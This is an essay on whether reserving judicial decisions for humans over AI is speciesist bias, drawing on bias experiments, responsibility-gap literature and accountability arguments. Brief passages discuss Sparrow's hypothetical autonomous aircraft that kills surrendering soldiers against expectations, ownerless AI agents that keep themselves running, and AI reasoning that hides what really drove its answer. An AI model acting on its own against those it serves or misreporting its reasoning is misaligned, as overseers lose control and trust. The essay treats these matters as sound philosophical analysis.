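The court ruled that the policy broke federal employment law by creating a hostile workplace, and that the residents' right to choose who cared for them did not excuse it. The court accepted that state law might entitle a resident to bring in a white aide at her own expense. It is worse for an employer to organize its staff around a racist preference than to tolerate one. Hospitals still have to distinguish between the two. Freeman (2025), in *Tread Carefully When Patient Refuses a Caregiver*, says that hospitals can accommodate some requests, but that reassigning staff can damage morale and the hospital's reputation.

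Chaney's humiliation has no counterpart in a ban on AI surgeons, unless AI systems are moral patients. The engineers who built the robot may be annoyed, but the ban doesn't rank them below their colleagues. The patients are the counterpart of the resident on the floor, because a hospital that banned the better robot would leave them all with the higher death rate, including those who would have chosen the robot.

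Most reserved decisions resemble the hospital's policy more than the patient's refusal, because they bind people who don't share the preference for a human. Article 22 of the GDPR is closer to the refusal, because it makes an exception for people who consent to an automated decision. Even a personal refusal can put others at risk, for example if a dangerous defendant insists on a human judge, who then grants bail by mistake.

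The ruling also gives the defender some support. The Seventh Circuit accepted that health-care employers may respect a patient's wish for a carer of the same sex, because undressing in front of the opposite sex affects privacy. A male nurse may be better at the job and still be the wrong person to bathe a woman who objects, so it can matter who does something as well as how well they do it. The court saw no similar privacy interest behind a preference about race.

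People who want human judges think their preference also has a reason behind it, and the surgeon case can't show that they are mistaken. That case is clearly racism because everyone already agrees that race is irrelevant to surgery, but the two sides disagree about whether being human is relevant to judging.

The charge of chauvinism therefore covers two accusations, unfairness to the AI and disregard for the humans affected. To support the first, a critic needs evidence that a particular system is a moral patient and has a claim to the office, which accuracy figures can't provide. The second requires error rates, facts about who suffers the errors and who agreed to the rule, and an argument that nothing justifies the harm. Research on machine consciousness has no bearing on it. Woods's evidence all concerns the second accusation, so it can't show that anyone has been unfair to a machine.

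### Could denying AI any interests be the bias?

A critic may reply that this lets humans off too easily, because humans benefit from the rule and also decided that the AI has no interests to consider. People have made such judgments before and been terribly wrong. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point to a long history, in which philosophers played a prominent part, of excluding people on the ground that they lacked some capacity, often reason. They object to making those outside the moral community prove that they belong when they have no way to do so.

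Suleyman's argument about training shows how this could happen. If an AI's statements about its feelings only reflect its training, nothing it says can be evidence that it has them. He is probably right to distrust such statements. But the same reasoning applies when an AI has been trained to deny having feelings, so its denials aren't evidence either. People would need other evidence, such as how the system works inside or how it behaves in situations it wasn't trained for.

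One can test whether someone's denial responds to evidence. Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, imagines a doctor who is short of drugs for heart disease. The only drug left usually fails in black patients, so she gives it to white patients. Later she learns that genetic ancestry predicts the response better than race does, and starts using ancestry instead. Jaquet concludes that she was not a racist, because she used race as a stand-in for something that mattered and dropped it when she found a better one.

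A person who says that AI has no interests because it isn't alive should be able to say what would change their mind, perhaps a machine that had to maintain its own body to survive. If they added a new requirement each time machines met the last one, "not alive" would look like an excuse.

Jaquet suspects that much of what people say about animals is an excuse of this sort. In a study by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, participants imagined they could save either a human or an "Atlan", an alien with human-like mental abilities. Only a third would toss a coin, and more than half would save the human. When the alternative was an ape with similar abilities, 85% chose the human. Differences in mental ability can't explain these choices, although loyalty to other humans might.

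The study gives the critic fair grounds for suspicion, but it can't show that AI systems have interests. The researchers told participants that the Atlans had minds, whereas it is disputed whether AI systems do. A prejudiced person can also be right by luck. For example, someone who despises all machines would be right that a formula for adding up age and past convictions feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar themselves decline to accuse sceptics of discrimination, and call the case for AI personhood "far less obvious" than the case for human equality.

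Bias can work in the other direction too. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026) predicts that some people will form emotional bonds with AI systems and therefore believe the systems are conscious. A critic who applies the doctor's test to sceptics should apply it to these people as well.

Even if the reply succeeds, it establishes less than the critic needs. A person who overcame their bias and believed that Claude could suffer would have good reason not to torment it. Sandle reports that Anthropic, which is unsure whether its models can suffer, is already introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of them. These safeguards protect interests the models may have without giving them authority over anybody. The critic would still have to explain why an AI that can suffer should also be allowed to sentence people.

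## Checking whether the preference comes from group bias

A critic may suspect that people who want human judges start from a feeling that an AI is not one of them, and look for reasons afterwards. Psychologists can test part of this suspicion by showing people the same worker, text or offer and changing only whether they think it is human or comes from a human. If the responses differ, the cause is either group bias or something people infer from the label, such as that a machine has no feelings, and it is often hard to tell which.

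In *Speciesism*, a short marketing article, Schmitt (2020) sees no reason to treat robots and AI differently from humans once robots look and behave like people and AI matches human intelligence. He warns that people may do so anyway, and he calls this bias speciesism. His usage is looser than Singer's, since a shopper who avoids a robot cashier isn't necessarily discounting anyone's interests.

### One photograph with two labels

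*Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), which Schmitt co-wrote, reports six experiments on robots that seem perfectly human. In four of them, participants saw a photograph of a real person. The researchers told some participants that it showed a human and others that it showed an advanced robot. Ratings run from 0 to 10, except in the last experiment, which uses 0 to 100. The effect size *d* is the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

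| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | Human or robot label; a third group saw actual robots | Comfort: 7.0 for humans, 5.7 for "perfect" robots (*d* = 0.54), 4.3 for actual robots |
| 2 | 301 | The same, with the worker in a pharmacy | Comfort: 9.1 for the human, 5.4 for the "perfect" robot (*d* = 1.52) |
| 3 | 201 | Human or robot label, in a health shop | Rating of the service: 6.8 for the human, 5.3 for the robot (*d* = 0.69) |
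| 4 | 200 | A video arguing that robots could, or could not, have conscious minds | Comfort in a shop with robot staff: 5.1 after "could", 3.9 after "could not" |
| 5 | 610 | Human label, robot label, or human label corrected to robot | Rating of the service: 6.4, 5.7 (*d* = 0.30) and 5.5 (*d* = 0.36) |
| 6 | 519 | Robots that die from dangerous work, robots that wear out naturally, or neither | Moral concern: 35, 49 (*d* = 0.50) and 51 (*d* = 0.57) |

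The human label helped in every experiment, but by very different amounts. The researchers registered their plans in advance only for experiments 5 and 6, and the gap between human and robot was smallest in experiment 5. The rating in experiment 3 also included a question about whether the worker would provide effective service, so doubts about the robot's ability may account for some of the gap in that experiment.

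De Freitas and colleagues think people deny such robots human qualities because they want to favour their own species. In experiment 3, participants read that the robots would be indistinguishable from humans "in every way" and could do everything human employees do. They still gave the robot 1.7 out of 10 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul, and the human 7.0. Participants who thought of the worker as less of a living thing also rated it lower on these qualities and rated the service lower. Once the analysis took these beliefs into account, the robot label made no further difference.

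That finding doesn't establish the motive. A person can accept that a robot would pass for human in a long conversation and still doubt that it is conscious, as Suleyman does. Experiment 4 suggests that this doubt has its own effect on how people feel about robots. Participants who heard a professor argue that robots could have minds became more comfortable with robot staff, even though they felt more strongly that such robots blurred the line between humans and machines. Dislike of outsiders alone would not easily explain why they became more comfortable. However, the experiment used a picture of an existing robot and had no human for comparison, so we don't know whether the whole gap would have closed.

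Experiment 5 offers better support for group bias. Two days beforehand, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans". Among the 65% with higher agreement scores, the human worker scored about 1.3 points higher than the robot. Among the rest, there was no reliable difference. But people might agree with such statements because they think robots have no minds, so the same doubt applies here. The agreement scores made no difference among participants who rated the worker believing it was human and then learned it was a robot, perhaps because they felt deceived.

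Experiment 6 was the most direct test of motive. Some participants read that robots with human-like minds worked in radioactive mines and died early as a result. They rated these robots' ability to understand harm at 40 out of 100, compared with 47 when the text mentioned no deaths, and showed them much less moral concern. Robots that died of ordinary wear didn't receive lower ratings or less concern. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to people who eat meat and play down the minds of farm animals to feel better about it. Alternatively, participants might have assumed that nobody would build a mining robot that could dread radiation. Under either explanation, the result has little to do with judges, because preventing an AI from serving as a judge doesn't exploit it or give anyone a reason to feel guilty.

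### Favouring humans without disliking machines

A preference for humans can come from warmth towards humans or from hostility towards AI. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, separated the two. Ten professional writers and the AI model GPT-4 wrote advertisements and campaign messages, and 1,203 people rated them. Among raters who weren't told who wrote the texts, the AI's texts scored 5.29 out of 7 and the professionals' 4.93. When other raters learned that a human expert had written a text, they scored it 0.09 higher and would pay roughly a fifth more for it. Learning that an AI had written a text made no significant difference.

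Respect for expertise doesn't seem to explain the bonus. A third set of raters knew that each text was written by leading professionals, a leading AI or both together, but not which. They rated the professionals' work no higher.

This comes close to measuring *w*, the weight that people put on having a human. The bonus in the satisfaction scores was about a quarter of the AI's lead, so the AI's texts still did at least as well as the human ones. *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, reports a larger effect. Raters who couldn't tell human from AI texts without labels preferred those marked "Human Generated" by over 30%. Because that figure compares one label with the other, it could reflect liking humans, disliking AI or both.

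Whether a preference comes from warmth toward one's own group or hostility toward outsiders matters less to the person who loses out. A doctor who loses a hospital post to the mayor's nephew gains little from hearing that the mayor has nothing against her.

Being seen as AI can substantially reduce what a person earns in bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain online in groups of three over points worth money. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. All the players were human, but some were described to their opponents as AI. In mixed groups, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less per round, £0.73 against £0.88. Most of the gap came from getting worse terms in deals rather than from being left out of them.

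Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether players cared less about an AI or merely expected it to behave differently in bargaining. The gap was nearly the same when players read that the AI was acting on behalf of a human (£0.148) as when the AI was independent (£0.160), although the study couldn't rule out a modest difference. So the gap doesn't seem to be explained by players seeing no point in giving money to a machine, and a bias against machines can hurt the people those machines represent.

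### People who rank humans highest and still trust chatbots

If the preference for humans came from a belief in human superiority, people who held that belief more strongly should trust machines less. Artur Modliński and Rebecca Trump found the opposite in three experiments with 525 Polish and American participants. According to the University of Lodz's *Study Results* (2025), people who believed more strongly in human superiority over other species were more likely to trust customer-service chatbots, especially when companies presented them as a way to relieve humans of minor duties. People who believed in it less strongly were more likely to see chatbots as a threat to jobs and human autonomy.

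Modliński's explanation, in an interview with Science in Poland, is that people who believe in human superiority consider routine work beneath humans. He expects them to object to AI taking over creative work, which they think only humans should do, but the experiments covered only routine tasks. If he is right, the same attitude could lead people to hand parking fines to software and keep murder trials for human judges. But people could also make this division because they think mistakes in murder trials are far more serious, so it wouldn't by itself be evidence of bias.

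Another study seems to contradict this one. In *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025), 214 people ordered fast food from a chatbot that made no mistakes. When the chatbot mentioned during the conversation that it was a program, trust in the retailer averaged 3.8 out of 7, compared with 5.3 when nobody mentioned it. The drop occurred mainly among people who scored high on a speciesism questionnaire.

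But the questionnaire includes the statements "I do not think non-human agents are clever" and "I prefer interacting with humans rather than non-human agents". The first expresses doubt about ability. People who agree with the second can be expected to react badly to a chatbot. Also, participants who learned before the conversation that they would be talking to a chatbot trusted the retailer as much as those who were told nothing. If the chatbot's belonging to another group were enough to cause distrust, telling participants early should have caused it too.

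### From shops to courts

De Freitas and colleagues chose shops because a shop assistant's biology should be largely irrelevant. They avoided childcare, friendship and counselling, where they thought biology arguably mattered a great deal. Defenders of human judges think that biology, or something closely connected with it, also matters in court. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, because the researchers assumed that biology was largely irrelevant in the setting they tested.

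Participants also had little to lose by preferring a human. The main experiments described robots as equal in ability to human staff. In a supplementary one, the researchers reminded participants of robots' special abilities, such as superior memory, and the bias persisted. But a better memory in a shop assistant matters far less than a lower rate of wrongful imprisonment. Someone who feels slightly uneasy with a robot pharmacist might still choose one without hesitation if it made fewer dangerous mistakes.

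*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* is closer to a court case, because it asked roughly 120 people whether a human or an AI should decide on a job application of their own. About 77% chose a human. On average, participants considered the AI more impartial but thought a human would give them a better chance of getting the job. One complained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". They seem to have been favouring themselves rather than humanity. The public has no reason to provide judges who can be charmed, even though a defendant might want a human judge for that reason.

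None of these experiments offered people a choice between a human judge and an AI they knew to be more accurate. Woods's patients who insisted on a human doctor faced a choice more like that, but their motives are unclear. Group bias is therefore a plausible partial cause of the wish for human judges, but we don't know how much it contributes.

### What a biased origin would prove

The cause of a belief matters most when people offer the belief as its own support. The American judge Richard Posner defended the priority of humans over animals by appealing to a moral intuition "deeper than any reason that could be given for it", which he felt no need to argue for. Jaquet quotes this remark in *Speciesism and Tribalism* and answers such appeals with a *debunking argument*. To debunk a belief is to identify what caused it and show that such causes are a poor guide to the truth. In Jaquet's example,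 Pam comes home and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. She then remembers eating mushrooms that make people hallucinate marsupials, so what she sees no longer gives her a good reason to believe in the kangaroo.

Jaquet traces the belief that humans matter more than animals largely to tribalism, the tendency to favour one's own group. Very little is needed to trigger it. In a classic experiment, participants who knew they had been divided into two groups at random chose to give their own group less money rather than give the other group more. A community that accepted extra wrongful convictions to keep machines from serving as judges would also be accepting harm to its own members to preserve a distinction between groups, though perhaps for a better reason.

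Jaquet gives two grounds for distrusting beliefs that come from tribalism. Tribalism evolved because it helped groups cooperate, which has no obvious connection with moral truth, and it has produced many false beliefs, including racist ones. This also weakens any appeal to how many people share the intuition, because if tribalism produced it in all of them, their agreement is not independent evidence.

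Since bias may be only one of several causes, Jaquet allows for partial debunking. Let *C*₁ be someone's confidence in a belief, and let *C*₂ and *C*₃ be the amounts that two distorting influences add to it. The justified confidence is then at most *C*₁ − (*C*₂ + *C*₃). If someone is 80% sure that only humans should judge, and 25 points of that come from tribalism and 15 from another distortion, then confidence of at most 40% is justified. Nobody has measured these amounts for the preference for human judges, so the formula only illustrates the argument.

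A defender can object that evolution shaped all our moral feelings, including the critic's sympathy for people who get bad rulings. If an evolved origin discredits one of these feelings, it seems to discredit them all. Jaquet replies that the case against moral judgment in general is much weaker than the case against tribalism. Moral judgment may be one use of a broader ability to reason, which evolved because it helped our ancestors get things right.

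Jaquet accepts that even a successful debunking argument only removes a reason for a belief and doesn't show that the belief is false. The mushrooms take away Pam's reason for believing in the kangaroo but give her no reason to think the kitchen is empty. A reliable burglar alarm that had stayed silent would give her one. Philosophers call the mushrooms an *undercutting* defeater and the silent alarm a *rebutting* one. Pam could also get new evidence for the kangaroo, for example if a sober neighbour saw it too. Similarly, someone may first want human judges out of tribal feeling and later argue that only a human can answer for a sentence. Her original motive isn't a fault in that argument, so a critic must find one to refute her.

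The bias can return if an argument depends on a premise that rewords the same intuition, such as that a machine has no business judging people. It is less clear whether loyalty to one's own kind counts as bias. *Humans First*, by Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,217 participants, in which many people thought members of every species, not only humans, should put their own kind first. The studies were mostly about whom to rescue, not who should decide. They suggest that many people hold a general principle of loyalty, which some philosophers defend with their own arguments.

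Debunking can still help decide between conflicting intuitions. Many people feel both that a defendant should get the most accurate ruling available and that a human should give it. If group bias accounts for much of the second feeling and little of the first, accuracy should take priority until someone gives a reason for the second. A legislator who says only that an AI judge feels wrong has not answered Woods's complaint about worse decisions. If the legislator argues that nobody could be held responsible for the AI's sentences, critics have to examine that reason, regardless of what led the legislator to look for it.

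## Testing the reply from accountability

People who say that nobody would be accountable if an AI sentenced people can mean at least three things. Suppose a court jails a man for a burglary he didn't commit. When the truth comes out, he may want the judge to face consequences for her mistake, to explain why she convicted him, or to accept that she wronged him. Each wish leads to a different argument for having a human judge.

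*Bearing sanctions* means facing a penalty or having to pay compensation for a bad decision. The argument is that the threat of sanctions makes people careful, that victims need someone who can pay, and that a machine has nothing to lose.

*Answering with reasons* means justifying a decision to the people it affects. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) treats this as part of responsibility, alongside liability for past actions and duties to take care in future. The argument for human judges is that a machine can't justify its decision because it never had reasons for it.

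A *fit target of blame* is someone others can fairly resent or condemn. The argument is that a grave wrong calls for somebody to blame, and that blaming a machine makes no more sense than blaming a landslide.

A person or company can be accountable in one of these ways without being accountable in the others. A company may have to pay for damage that was nobody's fault, and a minister may have to explain a mistake for which only a subordinate is to blame. A reform that requires someone to compensate the prisoner may still leave him without an explanation.

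### The responsibility gap

The argument from blame usually starts from the *responsibility gap*, where we can't fairly hold anyone responsible for a harm because a machine's behaviour caused it. Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, using the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible because they knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

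Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings, and nobody in the building controlled the lift. Better engineering wouldn't remove the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to learn.

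Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the idea to war. An autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for a threat; perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to try:

- The programmers may have warned the army of the risk, and they built the aircraft to make its own choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
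- The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose the target.
- The aircraft can't be a proper object of punishment, because punishment requires suffering, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that would satisfy a victim's relatives. If engineers ever built one that could, losing it would be as bad as losing a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

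Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but don't understand their actions well enough to deserve punishment. He thinks it would be unfair to the officer for an army to simply declare the officer responsible.

Sparrow holds that the least people owe an enemy is that someone take responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that without this they treat him like vermin. For him, a weapon that killed fewer civilians than human pilots do would still be unacceptable if nobody could answer for the ones it killed. He therefore offers a reason to prefer human decisions however well machines perform. The reason isn't about species, since he would also keep children from fighting.

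### Is there really nobody to blame?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of views on the gap, from fatalists, who think nothing can close it, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage. The paper argues that AI systems built to optimize something can't respond to norms and so can't take any of the responsibility, which stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible.

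Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks that there are too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they took every precaution. When an AI drives the lorry, this may apply to its software engineers, its testers, its users and the officials who checked it against safety standards.

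The people Kiener says must answer are not necessarily to blame, since his driver is innocent. Their answer can be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", which the child's parents might accept after an accident. But a prisoner who asks why he got five years instead of three needs to hear the reasons for his sentence, and an engineer who can describe how her team tested the software still can't give him those.

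Blame is easier to assign if we separate the choice to use a machine from what the machine then does. An officer who sends out an aircraft that she knows may attack surrendering soldiers is to blame for sending it. If careful tests had given her good reason to think it wouldn't attack them, she may not be to blame at all. Sparrow is right that some deaths will then have no culprit.

It is hard to see why accountability would justify keeping human pilots who unlawfully kill more people than autonomous aircraft would. Keeping the pilots would give victims' relatives someone to blame, but there would be more victims. Being able to blame a wrongdoer is valuable once someone has done wrong, but it isn't a reason to prefer more wrongdoing.

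Sparrow could reply that what matters is respect for the person killed, not having someone to blame. But someone can show that respect by accepting, before a mission, the duty to answer for whatever the aircraft does. If officers take command on those terms, and would lose their command rather than go to prison for an unforeseeable disaster, the arrangement is less unfair than Sparrow suggests. It requires a human to be responsible, but that person doesn't have to choose each target.

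### Judges who can't be sued and machines that could pay

The argument from sanctions fits poorly with how the law treats human judges and jurors. American judges are generally immune from suits for damages over their rulings, even malicious ones, and jurors face no penalty for a wrongful conviction. Judges can lose their posts for serious misconduct, but an honest mistake usually leads to nothing worse than a reversal on appeal. This immunity has a good purpose, since a judge who feared ruin might favour whichever side was more likely to sue. But a legal system that deliberately shields its judges from sanctions can hardly exclude machines on the ground that sanctions wouldn't affect them.

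Some non-humans already bear sanctions. Companies pay fines, compensate victims and lose licences. Leibo and colleagues would extend sanctions to some AI agents. They imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harmed someone, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The agent would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that people could identify it.

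An AI is hard to hold accountable, however. *What is it like to be a Judge* points out that a model's makers may retrain or replace it before an appeal court hears the case, and the model that made the decision would then no longer exist. Similarly, if a thousand copies of one model sit as judges and a court shuts one down, the other 999 will go on making the same mistakes.

How much this matters depends on what the sanction is for. Compensation doesn't require a continuous mind; a company that replaces its entire staff still owes the money. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. If the aim is to prevent the next mistake, engineers can correct every copy of a system at once, which is more than a court achieves by disciplining one judge.

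Appeals don't depend heavily on the original judge. An appeal court works mostly from the written record, and a human judge may retire or die before the court hears the appeal. If an AI gave the ruling, the authorities could store that exact version and run it again. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of what AI agents do that investigators could use to trace the cause of a harm.

In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists on October 30, Pope Leo XIV (2026) opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. He warned that this risks obscuring human responsibility and leaving people who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity. The danger seems real when the AI has an owner, because a firm could make its riskiest system a legal person with hardly any money and tell victims to sue the system instead of the firm.

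Lawmakers could reduce this danger by keeping the owner liable too, or by requiring a large deposit. The warning is less persuasive for the ownerless agents that worry Leibo and colleagues, because there may be no responsible human for legal personhood to obscure. But if legal status were easy to get, people might release more of these agents. An AI also doesn't need to be a legal person to make decisions. A state could let an AI sentence defendants while the law treats the AI as a tool and holds the state liable. The Pope's objection to personhood therefore doesn't show that a human must decide.

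### The Martian and the syntax monster

The argument from reasons is more closely tied to the decision itself. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), the legal scholar Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if its rulings were indistinguishable from those of a good human judge.

He imagines two nonhuman judges. The first is a Martian in a universe where physical laws determine everything. It knows where every particle is and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. The second, a "syntax monster", lives in a universe where statistical patterns determine every text, and it predicts the same judgment from patterns in earlier writing.

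Both rule that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian can only say that, given how particles were arranged, the court's printer would have produced this ruling if a human had been judging. The monster can only point to regularities in other texts. Neither reply tries to justify the order, which is what Tom was asking for. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle and not pay. He could do the same if a human judge's only explanation was that she hadn't had lunch.

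The standard is deliberately low. A judge's reasons don't have to be good, as long as they are the sort of thing that could justify a decision. "Because there is a rule" is enough. The standard doesn't apply to every job. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist relies on correlations too.

One could object that the Martian's printed judgment would contain excellent reasons, since it matches the human judge's word for word. The law professor Eugene Volokh, whom Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers at length, thinks there will be little reason to prefer human judges once AI can write persuasive legal arguments. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the printed reasons played no part in how the Martian reached the decision. This matters most when the law allows several outcomes. If a judge may give anything from three to five years, part of what makes five years the right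 sentence is that someone weighed the reasons and arrived at it.

The argument excludes the Martian because of how he decides, not because he comes from Mars. It would also exclude a human court that ruled on correlations alone, and would admit a machine that decided for legal reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers such a machine pure fiction, but he doesn't rule it out by definition. Because his argument depends on a capacity rather than on species, the charge of chauvinism fails if he is right about what machines can do.

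### Whether AI only correlates

Ebrahimi Afrouzi holds that all AI, present and future, works by finding correlations and using them to predict what humans would do or approve of. His example is software that removes hate speech by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag.

This description fits some systems in 2026 poorly. AI now proves theorems, including some that no human had managed to prove. Developers can train a system to do this by using a program to check each step and rewarding the system for valid proofs rather than for resembling a mathematician. Even if the system is only predicting which steps the checker will accept, prediction of that kind can produce new and valid proofs, so calling it prediction no longer shows that the system can't follow reasons. But law has no such checker, so success in mathematics doesn't establish that an AI would decide a case for legal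 reasons.

Older software raises a different problem for the premise. Matthias describes expert systems, which derive their conclusions from explicit, stored rules that people can read and correct. A program that calculates a fine from a table in a statute seems to apply a rule, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts "because there is a rule" as an answer from a human judge. Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits his assumption to systems that learn from data, but then draws a conclusion about all AI.

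Critics can also compare the machine with the brain, whose cells fire without regard to justification. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that brain cells should be compared with electrical circuits, and that reasoning emerges from brain activity at a higher level, whereas an algorithm is nothing more than its circuits. This step most needs defending, because he is willing to grant that a machine might be conscious and fully understand its own judgments. He then needs to explain why such a machine still couldn't treat a rule as a reason.

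None of this proves that today's AI systems decide for reasons. Changing the rule to see whether the ruling changes wouldn't settle the question, because the Martian would pass that test by predicting a human judge who would also have ruled differently. A model that writes out its reasoning may likewise leave out what actually determined its answer. Until people have evidence about what happens inside the system, they can reasonably doubt that an AI judge's stated reasons are its real ones.

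They should have some doubts about human judges as well. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concedes that a human judge's published reasons might not be the real ones either, but says we only suspect this of humans, while we know it of AI. If his premise about AI is uncertain, the difference is one of degree.

### Jurors who give no reasons

In many serious criminal cases, a jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. Jurors deliberate in secret, may vote the same way for different reasons, and don't explain the verdict. If giving reasons qualifies humans to decide, jurors don't appear to qualify. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls this objection powerful and isn't sure he can fully answer it.

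One of his suggestions is that juries decide questions of fact, for which correlations are good enough. But then AI systems could serve as jurors and find someone guilty of murder, while only a human could pass sentence. Most people who want humans to decide probably don't have this in mind.

He also suggests that each juror has reasons even though nobody hears them. This keeps the distinction between jurors and machines but makes it less valuable, because a convicted person who never learns the jurors' reasons hasn't received an answer. If neither suggestion works, he would limit his argument to trials without juries.

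The objection implies that a rule that reserves sentencing for humans because people deserve reasons should also require the judge to state them. Otherwise, the rule excludes machines for lacking an ability that the human judge never has to use.

### Humans who only sign

Many institutions try to secure accountability by having a human approve what a machine recommends, but this person may approve it without checking it. To check it properly, as Buddeberg explains, the person must understand the recommendation and the system behind it, and have enough time to consider the moral and legal aspects of each case. An official who approves 200 bail recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

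If one of those approvals sends the wrong person to jail, the official who signed the order will take the blame for a decision she had no real chance to change, while the people who chose the software and set her workload may escape it. By Matthias's principle this is unfair, because she didn't control the outcome. Sparrow sees a similar problem for fighter pilots whose screens show aircraft that an AI has already labelled as friend or foe, because the pilots fire but rely on the AI for the most important information.

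More time wouldn't fully solve the problem if the machine is the better judge. In the earlier bail example, the machine corrects 60 of the human judges' rulings and gets 20 wrong that the judges got right. If the only options are jail and release, the humans disagree with the machine 80 times and are right in 20 of them.

A judge loses the machine's whole advantage if she overrules it whenever she disagrees, and she adds nothing if she never overrules it. She improves on the machine only if more than half of her overrulings are correct, so she has to know when to distrust her own view.

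It makes more sense to hold the people with real control responsible. A law could name an official who decides whether to use the system, monitors its results, can withdraw it, and faces sanctions for doing these things badly. That official could be fairly blamed without deciding any individual case. Leo XIV demands effective, informed and responsible human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Concern about blame supports that demand, but it doesn't by itself justify his further claim that people must never delegate certain decisions.

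The official still can't tell the prisoner why he got five years instead of three. She can explain why the state uses the machine, but only whoever chose the sentence can give the reasons for it. If machines can't decide for reasons, anyone to whom the state owes reasons has a claim to a human decision-maker, even when the machine's sentences are better on average. Only this form of accountability can justify reserving the decision itself for humans.

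The claim covers fewer decisions than it may seem to. Ebrahimi Afrouzi does not object to breathalysers, because the law sets the alcohol limit and the device only measures. Legislators could similarly set the level of risk at which a court denies bail and let a machine measure the risk. Reasons also matter most to the person who loses. A machine might therefore grant parole on its own, while only a human who gave reasons could refuse it. However, victims could reasonably ask for reasons when a prisoner goes free.

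A preference for human judges on this ground is performance-independent, since it would remain even if an AI judge handed down better sentences. But the ground would disappear if researchers found good evidence that an AI judge decided for the reasons it gave. It can therefore support a ban on AI judges that lawmakers review as the evidence changes, but not a permanent one.

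## Testing the reply from shared vulnerability

As the law stands, an AI could not be put on trial, even if it decided cases for legal reasons. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base an argument for human judges on this difference between AI and human judges. They think the usual argument, that people catch errors machines miss, will weaken as the technology improves, so they ask what a court would still lack if machines judged better than people.

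They think the defendant would lack a judge who could have been in his place. They call this condition *role-reversibility*, meaning that the person judging and the person judged could each have been in the other's position.

### Why it might matter who can change places

The argument is about democracy, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. In a democracy, citizens govern themselves, and passing judgment on one another is part of governing.
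2. A judgment counts as self-government only if whoever gives it lives under the same law and could have been the one on trial.
3. An AI doesn't live under the criminal law and can't be put on trial, however accurate it is.
4. So a judgment by an AI isn't self-government, even when it is correct.

In his 2019 review of the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale quotes the passage that explains the second step. According to that passage, a judge should be able to say that the community has imposed these constraints on itself, and that someone else happens to be answering to them this time. The defendant should be able to say that citizens run this process themselves, and that someone else happens to be running it this time.

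Suppose a king who is above the law sentences a thief to two years in prison, and a judge who could herself go to prison for theft would have given the same sentence. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson still regard these as different judgments, because the king imposes a punishment he will never have to face.

The article's model case is the criminal jury. Twelve people take a week off work, decide whether a neighbour is guilty, and go home to live under the law they have just applied. The argument depends on jurors responding to the case as humans rather than as officials, with a feeling of "there but for the grace of god". It doesn't require them to have a better sense of right and wrong than officials do. Through their response, the court recognizes what a person loses by being convicted, even if a judge sitting alone would have reached the same verdict. The article presents role-reversibility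 as one of the best reasons to keep juries, not as the historical reason for them.

### A rule that would admit robots

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson anticipate the charge of chauvinism and reject speciesism outright. They hold that human decision-makers are not special as such, and that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

The reply denies the charge's second premise, that the rule depends only on species or substrate. Unlike a simple preference for humans, its principle would bar a human king from serving as a judge if he were above the law, and would let a robot serve if the law could put it on trial.

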